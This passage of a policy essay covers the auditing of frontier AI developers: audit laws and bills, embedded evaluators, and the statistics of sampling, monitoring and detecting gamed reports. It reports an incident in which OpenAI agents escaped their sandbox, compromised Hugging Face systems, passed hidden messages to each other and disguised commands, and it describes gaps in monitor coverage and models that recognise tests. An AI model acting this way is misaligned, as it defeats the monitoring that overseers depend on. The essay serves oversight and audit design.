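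New York's legislature passed a similar rule, an annual audit requirement, in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but the amended law dropped it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that this change aligned the law with California's, which has no audit requirement. Industry heavily influenced the negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they won't have to involve any.

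Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The developer arranges the evaluation, so it has considerable influence over its timing and who does it. The requirement also concerns the models themselves, and testing a model reveals little about whether staff read the alerts from the company's monitoring system.

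### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit of each "large" developer, defined as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. The audit would be much like the one in Illinois, except that auditors would explicitly have access to staff and systems as well as documents.

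A "very large" developer is one that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. It would also have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate as well as whether it follows its own framework. The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. To get a licence, the verifier would have to submit its methods to the government for approval.

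ArcaMax reported that an earlier draft, from June, had the verifiers working on a twice-yearly schedule. The newer wording makes it harder for a developer to prepare, especially because the verifier could ask for records "at any time" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). None of the other laws and bills described here gives an outsider this much control over timing.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements, and the summary lists the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. If the bill passes before 2028, the Illinois audits may never take place.

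The largest developers have made proposals too. In June 2026 OpenAI suggested turning recent and pending state laws, including the Illinois one, into federal law and then overriding the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic pitched a confidential draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico obtained in October. The bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI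 safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

| Rule or proposal | Status | Who sets the timing | What outsiders examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Once a year by law; developer and auditor arrange the date | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
| New York and California laws | Law; no audit | The developer | Whatever the developer allows |
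| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign | Largely the developer | Models |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | In committee | Once a year by law; developer and auditor arrange the date | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | In committee | The verifier, at least every six months | Whether safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic's draft | Not final; under revision | "Periodically" | The developer and its models |

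The thresholds in these laws set the sampling frame, and each law leaves out different companies. A company that has trained a frontier model, spends $2 billion a year on AI and earns $100 million would need an audit under the FRONTIER Act but not in Illinois, because its revenue is too low. A second company with a frontier model that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act. A third company that spends billions on research and has no products to sell would not need an audit under either law, though its models could be just as dangerous.

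### Who checks the auditor?

All the American audit proposals let the developer choose and pay its auditor, as companies do with their accountants. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees competition between licensed verifiers as a strength of the FRONTIER Act. It argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, which gives each verifier an incentive to be fast and competent. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

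Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects the opposite from Anthropic's draft. Hashim quotes his warning that auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Both predictions depend on what kind of audit developers want to buy. A developer that wants to find its own weaknesses will pay for a demanding auditor, but one that just needs a signature will look for an undemanding one, so the rules have to work for the second kind of developer.

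The FRONTIER Act is meant to deter verifiers from being lenient. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This deterrent works only if the government finds out about the inadequate safeguards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office in charge would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". If the office rarely re-examines a verifier's work, it may learn of a bad verification only after an accident.

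Brundage and colleagues would rather give the job to a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The non-profit could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Like the PCAOB, it would presumably have to choose which audits to reopen and keep those choices hard to predict.

### How much an audit can establish

Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much trust an audit justifies. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them and can mainly judge particular systems. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. At the higher levels, auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4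 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet possible and recommends research to change that. So for now, even a good audit can miss a determined deception like the one at Wockhardt. With an AAL label, readers would at least know how much the auditors had depended on the company.

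Audit results also go out of date quickly, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. They would base the timing of reviews on how fast the thing under review changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors could examine them in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as system settings.

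Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain business if it were adopted. But the proposal would also subject auditors to closer oversight, cooling-off periods and limits on their dealings with clients.

### The first evaluators inside

Most outside evaluators have tested models over an internet connection, usually before release. Such tests can't show how a company uses its models internally, which matters more as developers hand work to AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

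The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One person from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. This was a one-off exercise covering a single kind of control. The two organisations had agreed to it, and Anthropic could have refused.

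An incident determined the subject of the second. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally broke out of their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let staff from METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate how the models had behaved. The investigators planned two days on site but needed six to clear up questions and fill gaps in the information they had first received. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but the investigators still could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

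These cases show how much investigators depend on the host's cooperation. If OpenAI had insisted on the original two days, the investigators would have had to publish with more gaps or not at all. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance that evaluators can ask for further access and that the developer must explain any refusal.

Volunteering for an assessment also carries a legal risk. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its own security consultant had written. An embedded evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. As long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. The companies that volunteer may therefore be the ones with the least to hide, and their results will be weak evidence about the others.

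### When should evaluators come?

Charnock and colleagues compare four ways of timing an assessment for evaluators who are not there all the time.

An *ad hoc* assessment happens when the developer and the evaluator both want one, as with METR's pilot. It is easy to arrange and useful for trying out methods. But a developer may agree more readily when it expects a good result, and long gaps can pass between assessments.

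*Periodic* assessments follow a fixed schedule, for example every three months. They let evaluators compare results over time and check that the developer has fixed earlier problems. But the developer knows the dates, so it can curate its documents or coach its staff.

*Event-based* assessments follow a trigger, such as a jump in a model's abilities, a change in what agents are allowed to do, or a control that fails. They focus scarce evaluators on times when risk has changed. But only the company can see many of these triggers, so evaluators depend on the developer to report them, much as the FDA depends partly on manufacturers to report defects in their own products.

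*Unannounced* assessments are random spot checks within an agreed period. They have the same advantages as surprise visits to drug factories. The objections are again practical, since the developer may need time to vet the visitors, give them secure laptops and arrange supervision, and may have to pause or change a training run. Charnock and colleagues add that surprise helps little when what is being examined is hard to manipulate.

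They prefer continuous presence to all four, mainly because internal systems change so fast that a gap of a few months leaves a lot unexamined. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a control stops working at an unpredictable moment, stays broken for D weeks and leaves no trace once someone has repaired it. If evaluators visit for L weeks out of every T, the chance that they are there for at least part of the failure is

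(L + D)/T

as long as this is no more than 1. With a four-week failure and a three-week visit once a year, the chance is 7/52, or 13 per cent. With a three-week visit every 13 weeks it is 7/13, or 54 per cent. Evaluators who are always there can't miss the period, although they may still be looking at something else.

Continuous scrutiny has less of an advantage when failures leave records. An evaluator who arrives in December can learn from reliable logs that a monitor was off in March. Continuous scrutiny is therefore less necessary for finding past failures at a company that keeps complete logs its staff can't alter. But an evaluator who comes later can't prevent the harm that a broken control allowed in the meantime.

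Continuous presence also removes most objections to unannounced inspections. Once evaluators have their clearance, laptops and passwords, they can open a system on any day without anyone having to prepare for a visit. The FDA's staff in India have a similar advantage over colleagues who fly in from the United States.

Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events. This baseline is weak because it leaves out unannounced checks. A developer can prepare for the periodic reviews and has to report the events itself, so it would know about nearly every examination in advance. Even one or two random checks a year would change that, and the developer could vet the auditors when it signed the agreement.

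### Waiting for complaints

Inspecting only after someone reports a problem can work badly, as New York City's hiring-algorithm law shows. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have the tools independently audited for bias. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied largely on complaints to find violations.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to a guide by Braidwood (2026), the head of the AI company GLACIS. The Comptroller found that 75 per cent of calls about these tools to 311, the city's information line, went to the wrong place. The department has since promised to be more proactive.

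Most rejected applicants have no way of knowing that software screened them out, or whether the employer had it audited, so violations can be common even when complaints are rare. If one wronged applicant in 100 complains and three quarters of those complaints never reach the department, it hears about one case in 400. Repairing the phone line would raise that only to one in 100.

Outsiders know even less about what happens inside an AI developer. Illinois will let members of the public report serious incidents, and developers must report their own within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. But the incidents on the Illinois list mostly involve death, injury or other serious harm, or a model deceiving its developer. A monitor that stopped working would not be on the list unless something else also went wrong, and nobody would report a failure they hadn't noticed,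 so someone has to check controls that nobody has complained about.

### Evaluators who stay

After the incident at OpenAI, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised evaluators "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access.

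Anthropic announced its arrangement in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Amodei had earlier proposed allowing redactions only for information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, so that the company could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

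OpenAI's arrangement, described in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, divides the work among four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An agreed scope gives OpenAI a say in what each group examines, though four groups may together cover more than one could. Broad access should leave METR freer to follow up a suspicion at Anthropic, but much depends on how the company handles requests for things METR's staff did not expect to need. In both cases the developer decides what counts as confidential. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to state when a redaction affects their conclusions, which would let readers know that something important is missing, even if they can't see what it is.

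### What resident inspectors can and can't solve

Anthropic compared the METR team to resident bank examiners. The OCC keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Other industries have also had on-site inspectors for a long time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear plant, and American meat plants can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

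Staff can't prepare for a resident inspector's arrival, because the inspector is already there. They may still be on their best behaviour at first, like the hospital workers during inspection week, but that is hard to keep up for years. Residents also learn how a plant or company normally works, which helps them notice anything odd, and they can check months later whether a repair has lasted. Charnock and colleagues point out that a team already on site can start investigating an incident at once, instead of spending the first weeks arranging contracts and passwords.

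Evaluators who are always present can also see less, because staff learn which conversations to keep from them. Staff may censor themselves or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluators can't read. Evaluators therefore need access to system records as well as meetings and interviews.

The better-known danger is capture, in which inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. Resident inspectors eat lunch with the staff and may hope to work for the company. Their employer may depend on the company's goodwill for future assignments. Even an honest resident may stop recording a shortcut after hearing a good explanation for it ten times.

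Regulators have ways to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the companies they inspect. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and nuclear regulators rotate their inspectors. Charnock and colleagues recommend both measures for AI, as well as disclosure of financial and personal ties. Rotation is difficult because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and few people have the necessary skills. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Where there aren't enough people to rotate, colleagues who don't work on site could review the findings of those who do. That would reduce the influence of personal friendships, but it wouldn't help if the whole evaluating organisation had become dependent on the developer.

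A stronger check would be to have a different organisation re-examine a random sample of what the residents had approved. If it regularly found problems that the residents had not raised, it would be time to replace the residents. The IRS similarly reviews a sample of the partnerships that its model rated safe.

Resident evaluators at AI developers have less power than resident inspectors at banks and meat plants. A meat plant that shuts out its inspector has to stop slaughtering, but no law would make Anthropic or OpenAI stop training or using its models if its evaluators left. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to keep a verifier and give it access, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, but they could still choose which licensed verifier to hire. Until such a law passes, evaluators have access only while the developer allows it, and they may hesitate to press a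 request that could lead to their removal.

Even a permanent team of six can't read everything that a developer's agents do in a day, so it has to choose a sample to examine.

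## Drawing the sample inside an AI developer

Reading everything is too expensive, even with AI to help. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days. The investigators still had to let AI agents pick out most of the passages that people read.

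### What auditors can sample

An auditor inside an AI developer can sample from at least seven kinds of record. A transcript records what an agent read, reasoned and did. A training environment is a set of automatically scored tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Companies organise these records differently, but the table shows who would normally hold the list for each kind.

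| What to sample | List to draw from | Who normally holds it | How items go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Log of all agent runs | Team that runs the agent platform | Agents run outside the logged tools; transcripts break off early |
| Monitoring alerts | Every alert, including dismissed ones | Monitoring or security team | No monitor covers the activity; filters discard alerts |
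| Training environments | Environments used in each training run | Training teams | Staff replace a faulty environment and keep no copy |
| Model checkpoints | Storage records | Infrastructure team | Staff delete versions or leave internal ones off the list |
| Code changes | History of the shared code | Engineering teams | Staff or agents run code that they never add to it |
| Release decisions | Approval records | Safety or governance staff | Teams start using a model internally without formal approval |
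| Incident records | Incident log | Security team | Nobody notices the incident, or nobody classes it as one |

Some of these gaps have already occurred. Charnock and colleagues report that during METR's pilot at Anthropic, the monitors did not cover agents running outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed work that agents had passed to subagents. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic went unmonitored, but it did not run its monitors of model reasoning on the cybersecurity tests that the models in the Hugging Face incident were taking. A coverage figure like this depends on which activity the developer counts.

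Auditors should sample alerts at the point where a monitor raises them, because later filters can discard an alert before anyone reads it. They should sample training environments from those a training run actually used. Anthropic screens its environments before training, but the screening missed at least one faulty environment, and the company trained a model on it.

A list of public models is also incomplete. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but overlook a riskier version made for its own staff or for one customer.

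Even with a complete list, random draws work well for finding control failures that affect many runs, but not for finding rare harmful actions. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a harmful action, an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 3 per cent chance of seeing one. But if the monitor was switched off during 5 per cent of runs, the same 300 transcripts would almost certainly include some from those runs. To find rare harmful actions, auditors need alerts and other leads.

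### Checking that the list is complete

Training a large model takes a lot of computing, so auditors can look for undeclared models by comparing the computing a developer had with the computing it can explain. A developer with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If its declared training runs, experiments and products used 97 million and another 5 million were idle, 6 million are unexplained. That is equivalent to about 2,800 chips running all quarter, enough for a substantial training run.

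This check is hard to carry out today. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower assurance levels will have to rely on a company's own account of how it used its computing, and developers differ in how carefully they track that use. The check also can't detect small omissions, such as a few thousand missing agent transcripts, because they would be lost in rounding.

Auditors can find smaller gaps by starting from a different set of records and tracing items back to the list. METR did this at OpenAI, where agents that the company had meant to keep apart had found a way to leave each other messages. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could learn from these how the intrusion worked, but not how typical the attackers were. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for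 any agent that had used the message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

To test whether this larger set was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts captured only a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity, because many had pieces missing.

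The check worked because it started from the messages. An auditor who started from the transcripts and looked up their messages would have learned nothing about missing transcripts. Elsewhere in a company, auditors could start from bills for rented computing, network records or the code in a finished product. If they trace 100 randomly chosen items and find all of them on the list, probably less than 3 per cent of all such items are missing from it.

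A listed transcript can also contain false entries. METR estimates that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Auditors should therefore compare some of the sampled transcripts with logs that the agents can't write to.

For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to sample logs at random, along with records of the data, code and earlier models used to make each model. But a random sample of logs can't reveal a system that keeps no logs, so the proposal also includes records of computing use, comparisons of public with private documents, and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions.

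### Auditing what people understand

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI now writes at least three quarters of new code. Human approval is a control only if the approvers understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes questioning approvers to test whether they do.

Auditors would sample "contributions", meaningful pieces of research or development for which a person or team is responsible. A contribution could be an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and it may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Auditors would study the contribution, then question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, like the oral defence of a thesis. Those people would be allowed to use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer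 questions.

Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, and have a good grasp of the results. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because often nobody can. If they fail, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution until they have fixed the problem. Nobody has yet tried the method at a frontier developer.

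Auditors could choose contributions in several ways:

- by importance or novelty, such as a change to the system that monitors agents
- by coverage, so that every part of the company gets audited
- by warning signs, such as a team that produces much more code but reviews less of it
- by random draw.

To see whether review was already declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64 per cent for changes with signs of AI use and by 54 per cent for others. But the typical regular contributor also submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be making about as many comments as before, spread over more lines. Each line still gets less attention. The decline doesn't show that people understand less, and the proposal treats such figures only as reasons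 to look more closely.

Auditors prepare without telling the team responsible, and notify them only when scheduling the meeting. The meeting has to happen before anyone could make up for a lack of understanding. If it doesn't, the company has to hold the contribution back as if it had failed. Auditors also ask what people understood when they approved the work, and look for evidence from that time, such as notes and decision records. Someone who crams for two days may learn a lot about one contribution but will probably approve the next one just as carelessly.

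Late notice works only if the developer can't see what the auditors are reading. Researchers inferred the PCAOB's interests from logs of the filings its staff had opened, and a developer has much better logs of what auditors open on its systems. To hide what they plan to examine, auditors could ask for a copy of the whole code archive, or open many files they don't intend to use.

After preparing, the auditors may decide that a contribution needs no meeting, for example because the records show that people engaged with it closely. They must still hold a meeting for every contribution they drew at random. If they dropped the random picks that looked fine, the failure rate among the rest would overstate the rate for the whole company.

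### Are 17 audits enough?

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure, using the detection formula from the beginning.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They suggest that 17 audits a quarter, a modest number, is enough to detect failures at a company where 25 per cent of contributions would fail. If all 17 come out clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16 per cent. Detecting a 5 per cent failure rate with the same certainty would take 90 audits, and at low rates they would rely more on warning signs.

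The table assumes that failures are independent, but a team that has stopped reading its agents' code will probably fail in most of its work. As with the folders of batch records, this makes auditors less likely to find a failure if they do several audits in the same place. They will be tempted to do so because they have to learn how a part of the company works before they can question its staff. Suppose a quarter of teams fail every audit and the others fail none. If auditors do all 17 audits in three teams, their chance of finding a failure is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent instead of 99. They could avoid this by drawing at random within each part of the company, but that would take more preparation.

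If failures by well-rehearsed staff go undetected half the time, 17 audits give a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure, and it takes 35 audits to bring the chance back to 99 per cent.

The developer can also change the odds by deciding what counts as one contribution. Suppose it has 1,000 contributions, of which 250 would fail.

| How the developer draws the boundaries | Contributions on the list | Share that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find a failure |
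|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 1,000 | 25% | 99% |
| Each good one split into three | 2,500 | 10% | 83% |
| Every five bad ones merged into one | 800 | 6.25% | 67% |

The work is the same in all three rows. The company could do this deliberately only if it knew which contributions were bad, but it could also happen by accident, for instance if careful teams record their work in small steps and careless teams in large ones. Merging a poorly understood part with several good ones also creates a risk that a 90-minute meeting will never get to the bad part.

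Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution by its purpose and effect, not its size, but this helps only if the auditors apply the definition themselves. A more robust method is to randomly draw a unit the developer can't easily regroup, such as an hour of computing, and audit the contribution that used it. A contribution that used five times as much computing is then five times as likely to be drawn, so splitting or merging contributions doesn't change the chance of selecting bad work. This method would miss important changes that need little computing, such as a new rule for which alerts people review, so auditors should pick some of those separately.

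### Following leads without losing validity

Good auditors change their plans when they see something odd. This is a problem in ordinary statistics, because someone who checks the result after every case and stops when it looks significant will eventually get a significant result even if nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the audit as a series of bets.

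Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 90 per cent of test attacks in every type of agent work that makes up at least 5 per cent of the total. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the true rate is only 70 per cent. After each test attack, the auditor multiplies the money by a factor that depends on the result:

- if the monitor catches the attack, 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78
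- if it misses the attack, 0.3/0.1, or 3.

If the monitor catches exactly 90 per cent, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. If it catches more, the auditor loses on average. Both results hold whichever type of work the auditor tests next. If the developer's claim is correct, the chance that the $1 will ever grow to $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches $20 can reject the claim with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, no matter how often the plan changed or when the testing stopped.

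For example, the auditor tries five attacks in ordinary coding work. The monitor catches them all, and the $1 shrinks to $0.28. Then an engineer mentions that subagents are new, so the auditor switches to those, and the monitor misses five of the next seven attacks. After 12 attacks the auditor has about $42 and can reject the claim.

The auditor may use everything learned so far to decide which type of work to test next, but must then draw the attack at random from that type. Choosing the attack that looks most likely to get through would make the bet unfair. The result shows only that the monitor is too weak in some type of work. It doesn't give an average catch rate, because the auditor was looking for types of work where the monitor is weak.

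Zhou and colleagues tried the method on an AI tool that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from medical notes. The tool agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, above the target of 83 per cent, but only 58 per cent in the worst of the 28 categories. An automated auditor that learned from each answer concentrated on the weak categories and found the problem with fewer cases than methods that fixed their sampling in advance. Only an auditor given the tool's weak areas at the start needed fewer. In a separate simulation, an auditor with that information needed 15 to 25 cases.

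Passing an audit is harder to interpret. The auditor searches a set number of cases before starting to test whether the system passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before that point. A pass means that this auditor's search did not find a weakness. In the simulations, auditors that sampled evenly across known groups often passed systems with real faults. The method also ignores groups below a chosen size, here 5 per cent of the work, so it could pass a monitor that never covers a small but dangerous activity.

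### Who makes the draw?

EU law already has sampling rules for a related kind of audit. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must have independent auditors check their compliance every year. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to choose the size and method of their samples "without interference by the audited provider". The sample must represent the whole period and take account of changes to the service, and the auditors must justify their choice in the report. BDO's (2025) audit of the social network X includes an appendix on its test procedures and sampling.

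Article 12 sets no minimum size and doesn't require a random draw, so an auditor could defend a small sample picked by hand. But the rules require auditors to adapt their methods and run tests if they have reasonable doubts about what the company has told them, and to describe any changes to the original plan in their report. Readers can then see which results came from the plan and which came from following a suspicion. AI audits could adopt both requirements as they are.

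Auditors can most easily keep the company out of the draw by requiring it to hand over the list first. They store a copy, run a simple random-number program on it, and keep the result to themselves until they need the records. If they also save the program and its starting number, a reviewer can repeat the draw later to confirm that nobody tampered with it. This protects the company too, since an auditor with a grudge can't pass off a hand-picked sample as random.

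AI agents already sort alerts and read transcripts, but they may be unable to pick a random sample unaided. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to select about 1 per cent of customer requests at random for human review. One model came close to that rate, but someone who knew its selection patterns could predict its choices. The other three selected hardly any requests. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost every time.

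Anyone who checked only the selection rate would have approved of the predictable model. The remedy is to generate the random numbers with ordinary, trusted software and have the agent only act on them. Investigators need to take the same care. To estimate what a large set of leftover files contained, METR used a random sample that an AI model had selected. That is fine if the model ran a random-number program, but if it picked the files itself, the sample may not have been random.

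### A plan for one quarter

Suppose six auditors work inside a developer for twelve weeks, or 72 person-weeks. They spend 12 person-weeks checking that the lists are complete and writing their report, which leaves 60 for examining contributions. Each contribution takes one person a week to examine, including reviewing its transcripts, alerts and approvals and meeting the people responsible. A contribution fails if any important control did not work.

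The developer completes 2,000 contributions in the quarter. Of the 200 flagged by warning signs, 30 per cent would fail, as would 4 per cent of the other 1,800. That makes 60 failures among the flagged contributions and 72 among the rest, or 6.6 per cent overall. Last quarter, the auditors found ten failures, each in a different team. All ten teams say they have solved the problem, but three have not, and half of those three teams' new work would still fail.

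The auditors divide their 60 places like this:

| Part of the plan | Contributions | Failures found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by risk, from the flagged contributions | 20 | 6 | Over 99% |
| Random, from all 2,000 | 30 | 2 | 87% |
| Follow-up, one new contribution from each of the ten teams | 10 | 1.5 | 88% |

The follow-up places go to new work because a team can easily fix the contribution the auditors criticised and carry on as before. Each of the three teams has a 50% chance of being caught, so the chance that at least one is caught is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

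If the auditors spent all 60 places on flagged contributions, they would find about 18 failures instead of 9 or 10, but none of the 72 that the warning signs miss. With 30 random draws each quarter, they have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one such failure in a quarter and a 99 per cent chance over a year. If the failure rate among unflagged contributions tripled to 12 per cent, perhaps because a new tool had bypassed the monitors, the chance of finding at least one in the first quarter would be 97 per cent.

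Half the places is a large share to give to random draws, but nobody yet knows whether the warning signs predict failures at an AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking the signs against audit results, which requires auditing some contributions that looked fine. The auditors should report the random results separately, which the PCAOB's reports on the Big Four do not do. One quarter's random sample is too small to give a precise failure rate. If 2 of the 30 contributions fail, the true rate could be as high as 20 per cent. After a year with 8 failures in 120, it could still be as high as 12 per cent.

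If the auditors recognise only half of the failures they see, the 67 per cent drops to 42 per cent. They should start checking that the list is complete before they draw the sample.

Auditors should also spread the random draws over the quarter. Each week they can draw from the work the developer has just finished, and let chance decide how many contributions to take that week. If they took all 30 in the first month, staff could relax for the other two.

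After a year, the auditors can adjust the split. If the warning signs catch most failures, 10 random contributions a quarter may be enough, and the auditors can use the other 20 places for flagged work or for following leads. At the failure rates in this example, they would still have a 77 per cent chance over a year of finding a failure that the warning signs had missed.

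## Predictable AI tests: strategic reporting and models that recognise evaluations

When auditors pick work at random, a developer can't choose what they read. But auditors also rely on figures the developer reports about itself, and on tests of its models. A developer that knows which reports the auditors will check can be honest in those and slant the others. And if a model can tell a test from ordinary work, its behaviour in the test may not show how it normally behaves.

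### Honest on the audited dates

Suppose a developer has to report every six months the share of its monitor's alerts that staff reviewed within a day. The true share is around 50 per cent, but the developer reports 5 percentage points more. An auditor has time to check only some of the reports.

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this problem for any figure a firm reports regularly, using the half-yearly reports of large online platforms in the EU as a loose model. Each run lasts 12 rounds, or six years, and the true figure drifts slightly from round to round. The auditor checks four randomly chosen reports against the true figure and flags any gap too large to be chance. The table gives the results of 30 runs.

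| What the firm knows and does | Misstated reports | Runs in which the auditor catches it | Rounds that pass first, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the audit dates and is honest on them | 8 of 12 | None | – |
| Doesn't know the dates and misstates every report | 12 of 12 | All | 1.3 |
| Doesn't know the dates and is honest on four that it guesses | 8 of 12 | All | 2.1 |

When the firm knew the dates, choosing them at random was no better than checking every third report. Keeping the random dates secret was enough to catch both simple strategies Burnat and Davidson tried. The guessing firm would have escaped if it had guessed all four dates correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

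A more careful firm that misstates only one of the 12 reports would be less likely to be caught, because the auditor has a one-in-three chance of checking that report. By the earlier threshold b/F, the penalty would have to be at least three times the gain to deter the firm.

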